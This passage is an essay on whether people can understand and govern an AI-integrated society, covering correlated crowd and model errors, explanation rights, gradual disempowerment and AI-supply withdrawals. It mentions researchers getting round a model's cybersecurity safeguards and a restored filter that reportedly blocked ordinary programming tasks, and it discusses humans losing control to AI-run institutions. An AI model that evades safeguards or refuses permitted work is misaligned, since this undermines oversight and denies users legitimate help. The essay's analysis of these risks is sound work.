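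The evolutionary biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg have asked whether people and AI could combine in a similar way. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) describes the system they imagine, in which humans provide energy and reproduction while AI handles the information. As early signs, they point to AI's influence on people's choice of partner and access to education, the way people and AI shape each other, and people's growing reliance on AI for memory and decisions. Hochberg says that such a transition need not be threatening, since many earlier ones involved a loss of autonomy but led to more complex and stable forms of organisation. However, that stability may be little comfort to the people who lose their autonomy.

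For natural selection to act on groups, the groups must differ, leave offspring and resemble their parents. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, describes an experiment in which Dave Rogers and Ellen McConnell used an outside rule to impose these conditions on bacteria that had no way of reproducing as a group. They put equal numbers of red and green bacteria into 60 small wells. Every 48 hours they chose 30 wells, used two samples from each to start 60 new ones and discarded the rest. When they chose at random, the green bacteria outgrew the red and had taken over every well after 35 rounds. When they chose the wells with the most even mixture, both colours survived.

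Rainey thinks a law could do the same for people and AI. It would require people to have AI devices and to copy the contents to their children's devices. Children would then inherit their parents' genes along with an AI system shaped by their parents. If some combinations of person and AI left more descendants than others, selection would act on the pair. Rainey expects this selection to make people fully dependent on AI, so they wouldn't need to be fully dependent at the start.

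| Condition for a human-AI individual | How far it holds today |
|---|---|
| Using AI affects how many children people have | Perhaps, since phone apps already influence health and the choice of a partner |
| Each person's AI system adapts to her | Partly, through stored preferences and memory |
| Children inherit an AI system shaped by their parents | Only loosely, when parents pass on phones, apps and subscriptions |
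| Person and AI reproduce as a unit, generation after generation | No |

Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, describes three routes to such an individual. In the first, AI systems could persist without reproducing and change the conditions in which people live. In the second, they could reproduce by themselves and form partnerships with people. In the third, parents could pass them on to their children. Today's large language models roughly fit the first. They may affect human evolution, but they don't create a new individual, because the combination of person and AI has no offspring of its own. The Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026) stresses that the paper doesn't predict a transition. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions*, which introduces the journal issue containing Rainey's 2023 paper, describes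 work on such scenarios as more speculative than the research earlier in the issue.

In 2023 Rainey called transitions of this kind "imminently realizable". A government could pass the law on copying devices quickly, but selection on human families would be slow. The bacteria went through 35 rounds in 70 days. Thirty-five human generations, at 25 years each, would take 875 years, and the AI systems would probably be unrecognizable within a few decades.

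Companies could change much faster. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* notes that businesses vary and compete but don't ordinarily have offspring. A bank could have them if it stored its routines, training and decision rules in a portable AI system that could set up new banks and recruit their staff. Competition would favour the systems that did this most reliably, and the new banks would tend to keep employees who complied with the AI's routines. A loan officer could lose much of her autonomy this way within one career. Humans could end up essential but subordinate, like the mitochondria, and Rainey adds that having created AI would give them no special claim to be in charge of the resulting individual.

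Such an individual might not understand anything. Shi (2026) points out in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration* that many biological groups evolve as units without thinking as units. For a person and an AI system to think as one, Shi argues, they would have to maintain a shared record of events over time, use it in many kinds of task and revise it in line with the person's goals. One sign would be that the person's recollections changed the AI's record and that the record changed what she later remembered or concluded. Shi sets out five levels of integration, from using a tool to this kind of joint thinking, and says nobody has established that the highest exists. So a person could lose the autonomy that the integration argument mentions without gaining any understanding. The loan officer might follow the AI's routines in a bank where no one, human or machine, could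 explain why it refuses particular loans.

### When a thousand people count as ten

When people lose their independent judgement, others are affected too, because the group's combined estimates can become less accurate. Suppose 1,000 residents each estimate how high the next flood will be. If their errors are unrelated, the guesses that are too high largely cancel out those that are too low, and the average is far more accurate than a typical guess. But if everyone relies on the same faulty map, the map's error stays in the average however many people take part.

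The number of independent estimates that such a crowd is worth is

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r),

where n is the number of people and r is the average correlation between their errors. The correlation is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if everyone makes the same error.

The formula for the effective number comes from adding up the errors. If everyone is equally accurate and one person's error has variance v, the variance of the sum of n errors is made up of n terms of v, one for each person, and n(n − 1) terms of rv, one for each ordered pair of people. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average, v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. The average of m independent estimates has variance v/m. Setting the two variances equal and solving for m gives the effective number.

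| Average correlation between errors | Effective number for 1,000 people | Effective number for 1,000,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.01 | about 91 | about 100 |
| 0.1 | about 10 | about 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Even a weak correlation makes most of the crowd redundant, and recruiting more people hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r.

An AI system could therefore improve each person's judgement but make the crowd's judgement worse. Suppose it halves the residents' typical error from 10 centimetres to 5, but raises the correlation between their errors from 0.01 to 0.1 because they all use the same system. The typical error of the average of 1,000 estimates rises from about 1.0 centimetre to 1.6, but in a group of five it falls from 4.6 centimetres to 2.6. With these figures, the AI makes the average more accurate for groups of up to 50 people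 and less accurate for groups of more than 51.

### Crowds that talk to each other

People influenced each other's judgements long before AI. Jan Lorenz and colleagues (2011), in *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect*, asked 144 students in Zurich to estimate facts about Switzerland, such as the length of its border with Italy. The students worked in groups of 12 and answered each question five times. Between rounds they sometimes saw the group's average, sometimes every estimate, and sometimes neither. When they could see each other's answers, their estimates became more alike, but the group became no more accurate. The students also became more confident, apparently because they took agreement as a sign of being right.

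Later experiments show that influence can also help. *Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds* (Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola, 2017) found that groups became more accurate when all members had equal influence. People with better initial estimates tended to change them less, which pulled the others towards the truth. When one person at the centre of the network had most of the influence, the group's error was more likely to grow. An AI assistant that everybody consults would be in that central position. If it were much more accurate than the people consulting it, they would still become more accurate on average, but they would all share its mistakes.

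In *Aggregated Knowledge from a Small Number of Debates Outperforms the Wisdom of Large Crowds*, Joaquin Navajas and colleagues (2018) put general-knowledge questions to 5,180 people at a live event. The participants answered alone and then discussed some of the questions in groups of five. Averaging the agreed answers of four groups gave a better estimate than averaging thousands of individual answers. Although members of a group influenced each other, the groups didn't, so the groups' errors could still cancel out.

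All these experiments used questions with a known numerical answer. A group trying to explain why a bank refused a loan, by contrast, may need discussion just to find out which facts are relevant.

### Do AI systems make the same mistakes?

Asking a second chatbot protects people from errors less than it seems to, because different models often make the same mistakes. Elliot Kim and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. In one set of test results, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. The errors of larger and more accurate models were highly correlated even when different companies had made the models, so a second chatbot may not become a better check as models improve.

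Models also give similar answers to questions that have no right answer. Liwei Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most of the answers described time as a river, and a smaller group described it as a weaver.

Some of this similarity passes to the people who use AI. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Dhruv Agarwal, Mor Naaman and Aditya Vashistha, 2025) reports an experiment with 118 people from India and the United States, in which AI suggestions made the Indian participants write more like the Americans. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Qianyue Hao and colleagues, 2026) analyses 41.3 million research papers. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, but the range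 of topics that scientists collectively studied shrank by nearly 5 per cent. The study covers machine learning in general, not just chatbots. It is also observational, so the scientists who took up AI may already have differed from the others.

None of this gives a value of r for a whole society. Two people can write in the same style and still disagree, and a narrower range of research topics doesn't mean the research is wrong. But the evidence suggests that the correlation between people's errors could rise as they use AI more, and even a small rise matters in a large crowd.

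### Ten reviewers and one assistant

A collective also needs to notice when it is wrong, and a single dissenter can be enough for that. Suppose a bank asks ten people to look for a fault in its lending agent. Each has a 30 per cent chance of finding it alone, and an AI assistant has a 60 per cent chance. If their reasons for missing it are unrelated, the results are as follows.

| How they work | Chance that nobody finds the fault |
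|---|---|
| Ten people check separately, without AI | about 3% |
| All ten leave the checking to the same assistant | 40% |
| Ten people check separately, and then the assistant checks | about 1% |

Although the assistant is twice as good as any single reviewer, replacing the reviewers' judgement with the assistant's makes a missed fault about 14 times as likely. Adding the assistant after the reviewers have formed their own views gives the best result. In practice, people's blind spots overlap, so the advantage of keeping the reviewers' judgement would be smaller.

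Autonomy and collective comprehension therefore don't always trade off. Integration is most useful when people hold different information, as the sailors plotting their ship's position did, because they can combine it only by communicating. It also helps small groups, and it is safer in work such as programming, where a quick test can expose a shared error.

More integration makes a collective worse at finding its own errors when many people who could have checked something separately all turn to one source, particularly if the error takes years to show, as errors in flood estimates can. The shopkeeper knows from living in her street that it is on a hill. But if she and her neighbours all ask an assistant that relies on the insurer's map, each may decide the map must be right, and nobody will tell the insurer about the hill.

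## Can people govern a society they do not understand?

The shopkeeper's neighbours can vote for a government that promises to regulate insurers, even if none of them could find the mistake in the flood map. People have always governed institutions they only partly understood. How much they need to understand depends on whether they want to control the details of what an institution does, choose between its possible outcomes, or be able to stop or leave it.

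### The patient and the surgeon

A woman with a worn-out hip is considering an operation. Her surgeon would decide the details, such as where to cut and what to do if an artery bleeds. He needs years of training because he must have a good response ready for every likely complication, with no time to look one up.

The patient chooses between outcomes. She can have a new hip, take painkillers or put up with the pain. A coarse model is enough for that choice if it includes how likely the operation is to help, how long recovery takes and what will happen if she waits a year. The surgeon knows these things better than she does, but he doesn't know whether climbing hills again is worth three months of recovery to her.

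The patient can also refuse the operation or go to another hospital. Anyone can say no, but she needs some understanding to know when that would be wise. Once she is under anaesthetic with her hip open, she can no longer refuse, and stopping the surgeon would leave her worse off than letting him finish.

| | With a surgeon | With automated lending | Understanding required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering details | Deciding where to cut | Correcting a flood estimate before the bank uses it | Detailed, and quick enough to act on |
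| Choosing between outcomes | Having the operation or taking painkillers | Voting for or against a cap on flood premiums | A coarse model and honest figures |
| Stopping or leaving | Refusing, or changing hospitals | Changing banks, or making the bank switch off its agent | Little to say no, more to know when to say it and what would follow |

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. It gives the example of a farmer who has a great harvest but stays hungry because he can't cook. By this definition, a patient controls her health if she can decide she wants to walk without pain and find a surgeon who will make it happen. The paper adds that people can lose control at a lower level and keep it at a higher one, so she doesn't need to control the scalpel, but she does need to understand enough to know which goals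 are attainable.

### The ship and the shoe

In the 1920s, the journalist Walter Lippmann and the philosopher John Dewey disagreed about how much control citizens could have. Lippmann argued in *The Phantom Public* (1925) that only the insiders to a problem can understand it and act. An outsider who tries to direct them is like someone steering a ship from the shore. He thought citizens could take on the simpler task of supporting the government when things were going well and the opposition when they were going badly. He also thought that citizens who couldn't judge the merits of a dispute could at least notice which side refused to let anyone examine its claims.

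Dewey accepted much of this diagnosis but thought citizens could learn. In *The Public and Its Problems* (1927), he described a public as the people indirectly affected by other people's dealings, when the effects are serious enough to need attention. He thought modern publics were weak mainly because their members couldn't trace what was affecting them and so didn't find each other. He compared the citizen to the wearer of a shoe, who knows best that it pinches and where, even if the shoemaker knows best how to fix it. Citizens didn't have to do the experts' research, but they had to be able to judge what it meant for their common concerns.

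Neither Lippmann nor Dewey expected citizens to manage the details of government. Lippmann thought they should choose between the teams competing to govern, while Dewey also wanted them to help decide what the problem was.

Lippmann's approach works only if people can tell good results from bad ones, which is often hard. Suppose one surgeon loses 2 per cent of his patients and another loses 4 per cent. After 100 operations each, there is about a 27 per cent chance that the worse surgeon has had no more deaths than the better one. A nurse who noticed that the worse surgeon didn't wash his hands could have warned patients after his first operation. Voters have less to go on than patients, because a country has only one economy and holds an election every few years. If automated systems also produce the figures, as with Christiano's imagined police force, the results may look good because nobody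 is recording the bad ones.

Dewey's approach works only if publics learn, and sometimes they do. In *Impure Science* (1996), the sociologist Steven Epstein describes how American AIDS activists taught themselves virology and the statistics of drug trials. They won seats on research committees and persuaded scientists to run some trials differently. But these activists had an unusually strong motive and worked at it for years. Epstein also found that those who became expert grew apart from other activists, so some of the public's representatives were turning into Lippmann's insiders.

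Automated lending makes it harder for people to recognize a shared problem and organize around it. A bank might refuse loans to twelve shops on the same hill because of flood maps, but tell each owner only that her projected cash flow is insufficient. Each may then conclude that her own shop is doing badly, and none has a reason to call a meeting about the maps.

### When the results are good

Now suppose everyone knows that the bank's agent makes fewer mistakes than its loan officers did and rarely wrongly denies anyone a loan. Some philosophers argue that people would still lose something if they couldn't understand how the agent worked.

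John Danaher (2016), in *The Threat of Algocracy*, discusses rule by algorithm, or algocracy. He thinks public decisions are legitimate only if people can take part in making them and can understand how officials reach them. He builds on an argument against giving power to the wisest citizens. Even if some people do know better, the argument goes, others can reasonably reject the idea that knowing better entitles someone to rule. Danaher thinks an accurate algorithm poses a similar problem. He considers several remedies, including human review of decisions, enhancing people's minds and giving each person an AI partner, but doubts that they would be enough. The last two resemble what the integration argument recommends.

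Many respectable procedures would fail a strict version of Danaher's test. Few citizens, for example, can follow the models a central bank uses to set interest rates. Most people accept this because elected politicians set the bank's goal and can change its leaders, so citizens still choose between outcomes. Danaher's worry becomes more serious as more decisions work like this, because citizens understand less and less of what they are choosing between.

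Seth Lazar makes a more modest demand in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2024). He argues that reasonably competent members of a community must be able to work out whether those in power are using it legitimately and have the authority to do so. A judge who convicts a guilty man because somebody bribed her has reached the right result illegitimately, and nobody could discover this from the verdict alone. For Lazar, therefore, the powerful owe explanations to the whole community as well as to the person they decided about. If a tax office uses an AI system to choose whom to investigate, people it has never investigated also have a claim to know how it chooses. They don't need to know every step of the computation to tell who authorised the system and whether it follows the rules the office announced. (Whether the law can secure such explanations is a separate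 matter.)

In *Freedom at Work* (2022), Kate Vredenburgh argues that explanations of how institutions work have value in themselves, because people use them to work out where they stand in relation to the institutions they live with. A courier, for example, might work for an app that pays her well but assigns her shifts in a way she can't make sense of. She doesn't know whether it rewards speed, politeness or working on Sundays, so she can't tell whether she is doing a job she believes in, one she should try to change or one she merely puts up with. Vredenburgh calls this condition alienation, and higher pay would not end it.

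Weber's streetcar passengers didn't know physics, but they knew what a streetcar was for, what the conductor expected of them and why the fare had gone up. The courier lacks that kind of knowledge, so the passengers are not a counterexample, even though their ignorance did not obviously alienate them.

No experiment can show whether Danaher, Lazar and Vredenburgh are right, because they are arguing about what is valuable. Someone who cares only about results can reject all three arguments. But she will still need people who can tell whether the results are good. For rare floods or slow changes in lending, judging the results takes some understanding of how the system works.

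### Informed and no longer needed

Understanding a society may also not be enough to govern it. According to the gradual disempowerment thesis, people could understand quite well what was happening to them and still lose their influence, because institutions would no longer need them.

Kulveit and colleagues think institutions serve people's interests for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Institutions also depend on people to do their work, which gives them a reason to keep people healthy, educated and reasonably content. This dependence is easy to overlook because it has existed in every society so far.

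People have money to spend mainly because others need their labour. Wages have made up about 60 per cent of American national income for over a century, and consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending. If AI does most of the work, less of the money will go to workers, and companies will have less reason to make what workers want. Workers would also have less power to steer the economy deliberately, such as by striking. Suppose a strike by a port's dockers costs its owners 2 million a day. If machines take over 95 per cent of the work, the same strike would cost 100,000. The dockers would know as much about ports and strikes as before, but the owners could more easily afford to wait for the strike to end.

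This loss could be hard to notice because people might be getting richer. If an economy grew tenfold while the share going to people fell from 60 to 12 per cent, their income would still double. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people would struggle to afford basic needs, perhaps because AI companies outbid them for land and energy.

Ideas have so far needed people to spread them. An ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear along with them, which limited how harmful it could become. AI systems that wrote, recommended and passed on ideas themselves would remove that limit. Kulveit and colleagues also describe a milder outcome, in which human culture as a whole flourishes but has little effect on where society is going. They compare this to the situation of Indigenous peoples in North America. Modern tools have helped Indigenous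 artists make more elaborate work and reach more people, yet their cultures remain marginal in the countries where they live.

The state depends on people for taxes, soldiers and officials. Police officers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and a government that angers too many of the people it depends on may fall. AI could replace much of this labour and help a government predict protests and stop them early. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a state to those that live on oil revenue and can ignore their citizens. People might still vote, but politicians would rely on AI systems to decide which laws to pass and even to understand existing ones.

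The comparison with oil states also offers some hope. Norway became a major oil exporter and stayed democratic, perhaps because its democratic institutions were much older than its oil industry. Institutions that people strengthen before losing influence might keep working afterwards.

Using one system to repair another would be harder. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people could buy what they needed. But they would then depend for their living on a state that no longer depended on their taxes.

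Better information would not solve this problem. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of national income, the share of major company decisions that AI makes and the complexity of new laws. Economists could publish these figures every year and human influence could still decline. The figures would be most useful early, while people can still respond through strikes, votes and taxes.

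*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that understanding would decline as well. Like Krook, it predicts that institutions will hand decisions to AI and that people will get worse at making them, but it concludes that people would then be unable to contest AI's decisions and would lose their influence permanently. That conclusion is too strong, because people who are out of practice can still contest decisions, though badly, and a scandal can bring in lawyers and journalists who have kept their skills.

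### Would people put up with it?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that in Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, each loss of human influence leads to another and nothing counteracts the decline. In his view, they treat people as onlookers, even though disruptive technologies have repeatedly provoked organised resistance.

English textile workers known as Luddites smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers smashed threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023, Hollywood writers went on strike partly over AI. Jedlička points out that AI threatens many highly skilled workers, who may be better at organising than earlier victims of automation. He also expects countries to diverge. The European Union has a tradition of protecting workers, for instance, and China's ruling party can restrict what companies do with AI. Such differences make a single worldwide decline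 less likely.

Jedlička imagines society splitting into "AI-loyalists", whose jobs or friendships depend on AI, and radicals who oppose it. Conflict between them might come before the technology that people fear. If enough people believed that machines were about to surpass them, their reaction could redirect or halt AI development, making their prediction false. He calls such a break a social singularity.

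Resistance of this kind doesn't require people to understand AI. A bank can fail because its customers wrongly believe it will, and Jedlička notes that the political effect of layoffs depends on whom the public blames, whether or not AI caused them. Conflict can therefore correct a society that nobody understands, but it may change the wrong thing. An angry public might ban the bank's lending agent and leave the insurer's flood map unchanged.

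Kulveit and colleagues do not seem to have replied to Jedlička directly. In *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, Kulveit had already rejected complete technological determinism while criticising a blog post by the company Mechanize. He wrote that humanity isn't very coordinated at present, but a civilisation able to act on its intentions could choose which technologies to develop. The original paper also considers ways of pushing back, including taxes on AI and laws requiring human oversight. Kulveit and colleagues expect these to be mainly stopgaps, because companies have more to gain from getting round a rule when it costs them more profit.

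The historical cases give each side some support. The writers stopped work for 148 days and won limits on how studios could use AI, but they won because the studios still needed writers. The Luddites had less to bargain with, and the government sent thousands of soldiers against them. Resistance is likely, as Jedlička says, but it works best while people can still withhold something that others need. Jedlička accepts that the gradual scenario could continue for a long time before unrest interrupted it, and by then people might have much less to withhold. He also accepts that a failed revolt could strengthen those in power for decades.

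### Who has the last word?

The sovereignty of a person, of a state and of humanity as a whole can conflict, and each has its own limits.

*Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (2025) suggests asking whether an outside influence on a person comes from authorities that people recognise and whether they have meaningful ways to resist it. The shopkeeper recognises her bank's right to refuse a loan, and she can complain to the bank. She has never heard of the agent that raised her flood estimate, so she can't recognise its authority or resist it. Personal sovereignty therefore requires at least enough understanding to know who is making the decision.

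A state has authority over what happens on its territory. It can forbid its banks from using a foreign AI model, but it can't order a foreign company to keep supplying one. It may also have the legal right to ban AI but be unable to do so, because its hospitals and tax offices would stop working.

Humanity as a whole has no government that could exercise final authority. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* counts a group's failure to choose goals together as one way of losing control, and by that standard humanity has never had much control. Claims about human sovereignty make more sense as a demand that some people, rather than machines, have the last word. The demand doesn't specify which people, so one country's government might meet it by deciding for everyone else.

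### Nineteen days without Fable

How much someone depends on a supplier shows in what would happen if the supplier withdrew, and much less in who has authority on paper. Suppose the shopkeeper's AI assistant disappears overnight. If she still knows how to keep accounts, she might lose 40 a day in extra work for ten days until she finds a replacement, or 400 in all. If she has forgotten, she might have to pay an accountant 120 a day for 60 days while she relearns, or 7,200 in all. She depends on the assistant far more in the second case, even though the assistant is the same.

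In 2026, two AI companies showed how such withdrawals can happen. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and a less restricted model, Mythos 5, on 9 June. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 after US lifts export controls* (2026), the American government imposed export controls three days later, after Amazon researchers reported a way round some of Fable's cybersecurity safeguards. It ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals. Anthropic couldn't reliably check every user's nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. The Geek's *Claude Fable 5 возвращается* reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply, and that the ban covered its own foreign employees.

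Fable came back on 1 July, after 19 days, with an extra filter that sends suspicious requests to an older model. Some users said the filter also caught ordinary programming tasks. International Business Times UK's *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'* reports that one group's debugging score for the model fell from 86.2 to 25.9, though nobody has verified this independently. If the complaints are right, the test should also cover whether a system works as well after it returns as it did before.

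The Fable case is better evidence about sovereignty than about dependence. One government issued an order, and people in every other country lost access without their own governments having any say. American users lost access too, although the order didn't cover them. The case is a weak test of dependence because hardly anyone can have come to depend on a model within three days, and users had other models to turn to.

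The second case gave people more warning. In August, SpaceX bought Cursor, a popular programming tool that offers AI models from several companies. On 28 August, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it meant to stop supplying its models to Cursor on 12 November. That gave Cursor 76 days, the longest notice the contract provided. OpenAI said it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would keep to OpenAI's terms of service.

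Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, said his company had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure", but he also said that OpenAI's models served only about 5 per cent of its user traffic, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. Developers could have kept using the models inside Cursor by paying OpenAI directly or going through a cloud company. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026) reports that Anthropic promised more computing power for its own models in Cursor. By the withdrawal test, Cursor depended heavily on AI models but rather little on OpenAI. Truell had an interest in playing down the damage, and a share of traffic doesn't measure how important the work was, but Cursor did have substitutes.

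OpenAI did not carry out the cutoff. On 12 November, it extended Cursor's access without setting a new date, as Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* reports. On 2 December, it agreed to keep supplying the tool, by then renamed Grok Build, under stronger protections for OpenAI's models. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) adds that neither company disclosed the financial terms. The programmers who used the tool had no part in either decision, and they had to plan for the cutoff for three months.

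### A model of one's own

Before 2026, several governments had begun to prepare for foreign suppliers cutting them off. In June 2025, the British government set aside up to £500 million for a Sovereign AI Unit. The European Commission's *AI Continent Action Plan* (2025) proposed up to five very large computing centres for training AI, and South Korea chose five teams to build Korean models. The United States instead promoted exports of complete American AI systems through an executive order in July 2025, partly so that other countries would rely less on technology from its adversaries, though they would also rely more on American companies.

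A domestic model only partly passes the withdrawal test. In September 2025, Swiss universities released Apertus, a language model that anyone can download. If every foreign company stopped serving Switzerland, Swiss hospitals could still run Apertus on their own computers. But it was less capable than the best commercial models. The universities had also trained it on chips from the American company Nvidia, and they would probably need more of them to build a successor.

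Such policies protect states better than they protect citizens. A government that owned its country's AI and funded itself from the profits might need its people less, as Kulveit and colleagues fear. And if a Swiss bank's agent used a Swiss model to refuse a shopkeeper's loan, Switzerland would depend less on foreign companies, but the shopkeeper would find it just as hard to learn about the flood estimate.

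## Can society be kept understandable to people who stay separate?

The shopkeeper might learn why her insurer raised its flood estimate if a law required the insurer to explain it, but she wouldn't learn this from a national AI model. Rights to records and explanations are the obvious remedy for people who lack access. They do less for people who can't keep up with a system's speed, don't share its concepts or are out of practice in dealing with it. These people need other remedies, such as enforced delays, AI explainers and a chance to do some of the work.

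### A phone contract for ten euros

In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a woman a 10-euro-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor risk in an automated assessment. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) notes that her credit score was good. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, and an Austrian court found that the agency hadn't provided it. A second Austrian court then asked the EU's highest court what the agency had to do.

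According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the agency must describe the procedure it actually used so that the customer can understand which of her personal data went into it and how. Handing over the algorithm isn't enough, because that would be neither concise nor intelligible. The judges suggested telling the customer how much different data would have changed the result, which is almost exactly Woodward's test of an explanation. A company that claims trade secrets must show them to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

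By this standard, "insufficient projected cash flow" is a poor explanation. A better letter would tell the shopkeeper that her insurance premium had counted against her, and how low it needed to be for her to get the loan. The bank's agent already has these figures, so writing the letter would take little extra work. But the GDPR protects people, not companies, so she would probably lose this right if she turned her shop into a limited company. The letter also wouldn't explain how the premium was set. She would have to ask the insurer, which might argue that a flood estimate for a whole street isn't her personal data.

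The European Commission's *Article 86* gives the text of a second right to an explanation, contained in the EU's AI Act. A person has this right when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk AI system, and the decision significantly affects her in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR right, which concerns decisions a machine makes essentially alone, Article 86 would still apply if the bank had a loan officer sign every refusal.

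Leaseurope, a trade association for leasing companies, notes that systems for assessing people's creditworthiness count as high-risk. The Act's list of high-risk uses also includes pricing life and health insurance, but not insuring a shop against floods. Article 86 would therefore cover the bank's agent but not the insurer's, where the mistake is. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, also expects the article to have a limited effect, because it covers only high-risk systems and remains secondary to the GDPR.

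It isn't even clear when Article 86 begins to help anyone. An Austrian government guide, the Sozialministerium's *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025), gave the date as 2 August 2026, when most of the Act began to apply. But the EU amended the Act shortly before then. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the rules that classify uses such as lending as high-risk now apply only from 2 December 2027. The amended *Article 113*, which sets the dates, postpones those rules, but they are in a different chapter from Article 86. On a literal reading, borrowers have had the right since August 2026, but it depends on a classification that takes effect 16 months later. Until then, a borrower who relies on the right may first have to argue that it covers her.

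Even a clear right to information can achieve little if people can't understand the information or act on it. Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga (2025), in *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems*, use David Heald's distinction between nominal transparency, where an organisation releases information, and effective transparency, where people can understand and use it. An organisation can hide something by releasing so much that nobody can find it. Murray-Rust and colleagues also want transparency to give people some way to act. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the consumer federation BEUC, also says explanations must enable people to challenge a decision. If the insurer sent the shopkeeper its flood map but accepted no corrections, she would understand her refusal much better but still couldn't get the loan.

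### Fourteen days to object

A delay gives people time to read the records before a decision takes effect. Stock exchanges have the most experience with such delays. After the crash of 2010, American exchanges adopted a rule that pauses trading in a share for five minutes if its price stays at the edge of a permitted range for 15 seconds. They also pause the whole market for 15 minutes if an index of 500 large companies falls by 7 per cent, which happened on four days in March 2020. Trading resumed the same day each time.

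Delays can also add to the confusion. On 24 August 2015, American exchanges paused trading in individual shares and funds almost 1,300 times, and traders struggled to value funds when they couldn't see current prices for the shares in them. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that closed its stock market for the rest of the day if it fell 7 per cent. Many observers think traders rushed to sell before a closure could stop them. The rule closed the market early on two of its first four days, and regulators then dropped it.

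A pause of a few minutes gives a trader time to check whether a price is an error, but it is far too short to produce an explanation like the one that took regulators five months in 2010. Loans could be delayed for longer, because a shop refit can usually wait. Suppose the insurer had to tell customers about a new flood estimate immediately, but nobody could use it against them for 14 days. The shopkeeper could then mention the hill before the bank's agent saw the new premium.

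This would work only if someone at the insurer had time to listen. If the insurer raises 30 estimates a day and its underwriter can review ten, 280 of the 420 raised in a fortnight will take effect without review, and a longer delay will only lengthen the queue. But if the underwriter reviews an estimate only when a customer objects, and one customer in ten does, she will have three cases a day and can easily keep up. The customers would do most of the checking, using what they know about their own streets.

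If its new estimate was right, the insurer would lose money by charging too little for two weeks. An insurer that delayed alone would probably lose money to faster rivals, so the delay would have to apply to all insurers. The delay also wouldn't help a customer who didn't know enough to object.

### Predicting a feed

A company can make an AI system easier to follow by building it around concepts that people already have. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) tested when this works. They showed 1,250 Americans a feed of political posts ranked by one of 25 algorithms, without telling them how the algorithm ranked posts. Participants then repeatedly guessed which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher. At first they learned after each guess whether they were right, and then continued without feedback.

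The researchers expected people to succeed only if the algorithm used a concept that readily comes to mind, the concept was a single coherent idea, and the algorithm applied it much as a person would.

| The algorithm favours posts with | Comes to mind? | A single idea? | Applied as a person would? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The most likes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The most factual tone, as rated by the language model GPT-4o | Yes | Yes | Yes |
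| The most commas as a share of punctuation | No | Yes | Yes |
| The highest score for likes minus 20 times retweets, divided by views | Yes | No | Yes |
| The most likes, after random changes to the counts | Yes | Yes | No |

Participants guessed correctly 85 per cent of the time when the algorithm met all three conditions and 54 per cent of the time otherwise, barely better than chance. They were right 79.6 per cent of the time about the least predictable algorithm that met all the conditions, and 61.6 per cent of the time about the most predictable one that did not. The complexity of the computation mattered very little. For example, participants could predict a large language model's judgement of tone but not a simple count of commas.

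This is good news for outsiders, because the participants never looked inside the algorithms and had only about 20 minutes. But like a person watching Woodward's barometer, someone can predict what an algorithm will do and still be wrong about the cause. Eight per cent of participants guessed at least 80 per cent of the pairs correctly with a theory that had little or nothing to do with the real algorithm. If a feed ranks posts by likes, for example, someone who thinks it ranks them by retweets will often predict the order correctly, because popular posts tend to have plenty of both.

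Popowski and colleagues also decided themselves which algorithms met each condition, and some of the algorithms were contrived. Still, their method would suit lending quite well. Before allowing a bank to use a new agent, a regulator could ask a panel of borrowers to predict the agent's decisions. An agent that projects a surplus and compares it with repayments would have a fair chance of passing. One that relied on 300 unnamed numbers would probably fail, and the bank would have to give up any extra accuracy they provided.

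### Checking an AI explainer

If the bank keeps its 300 numbers, the shopkeeper could ask an AI system to explain them. But a person who needs AI to explain an AI-run society can't check the explanation on their own, and using a second AI system to check the first raises the same problem.

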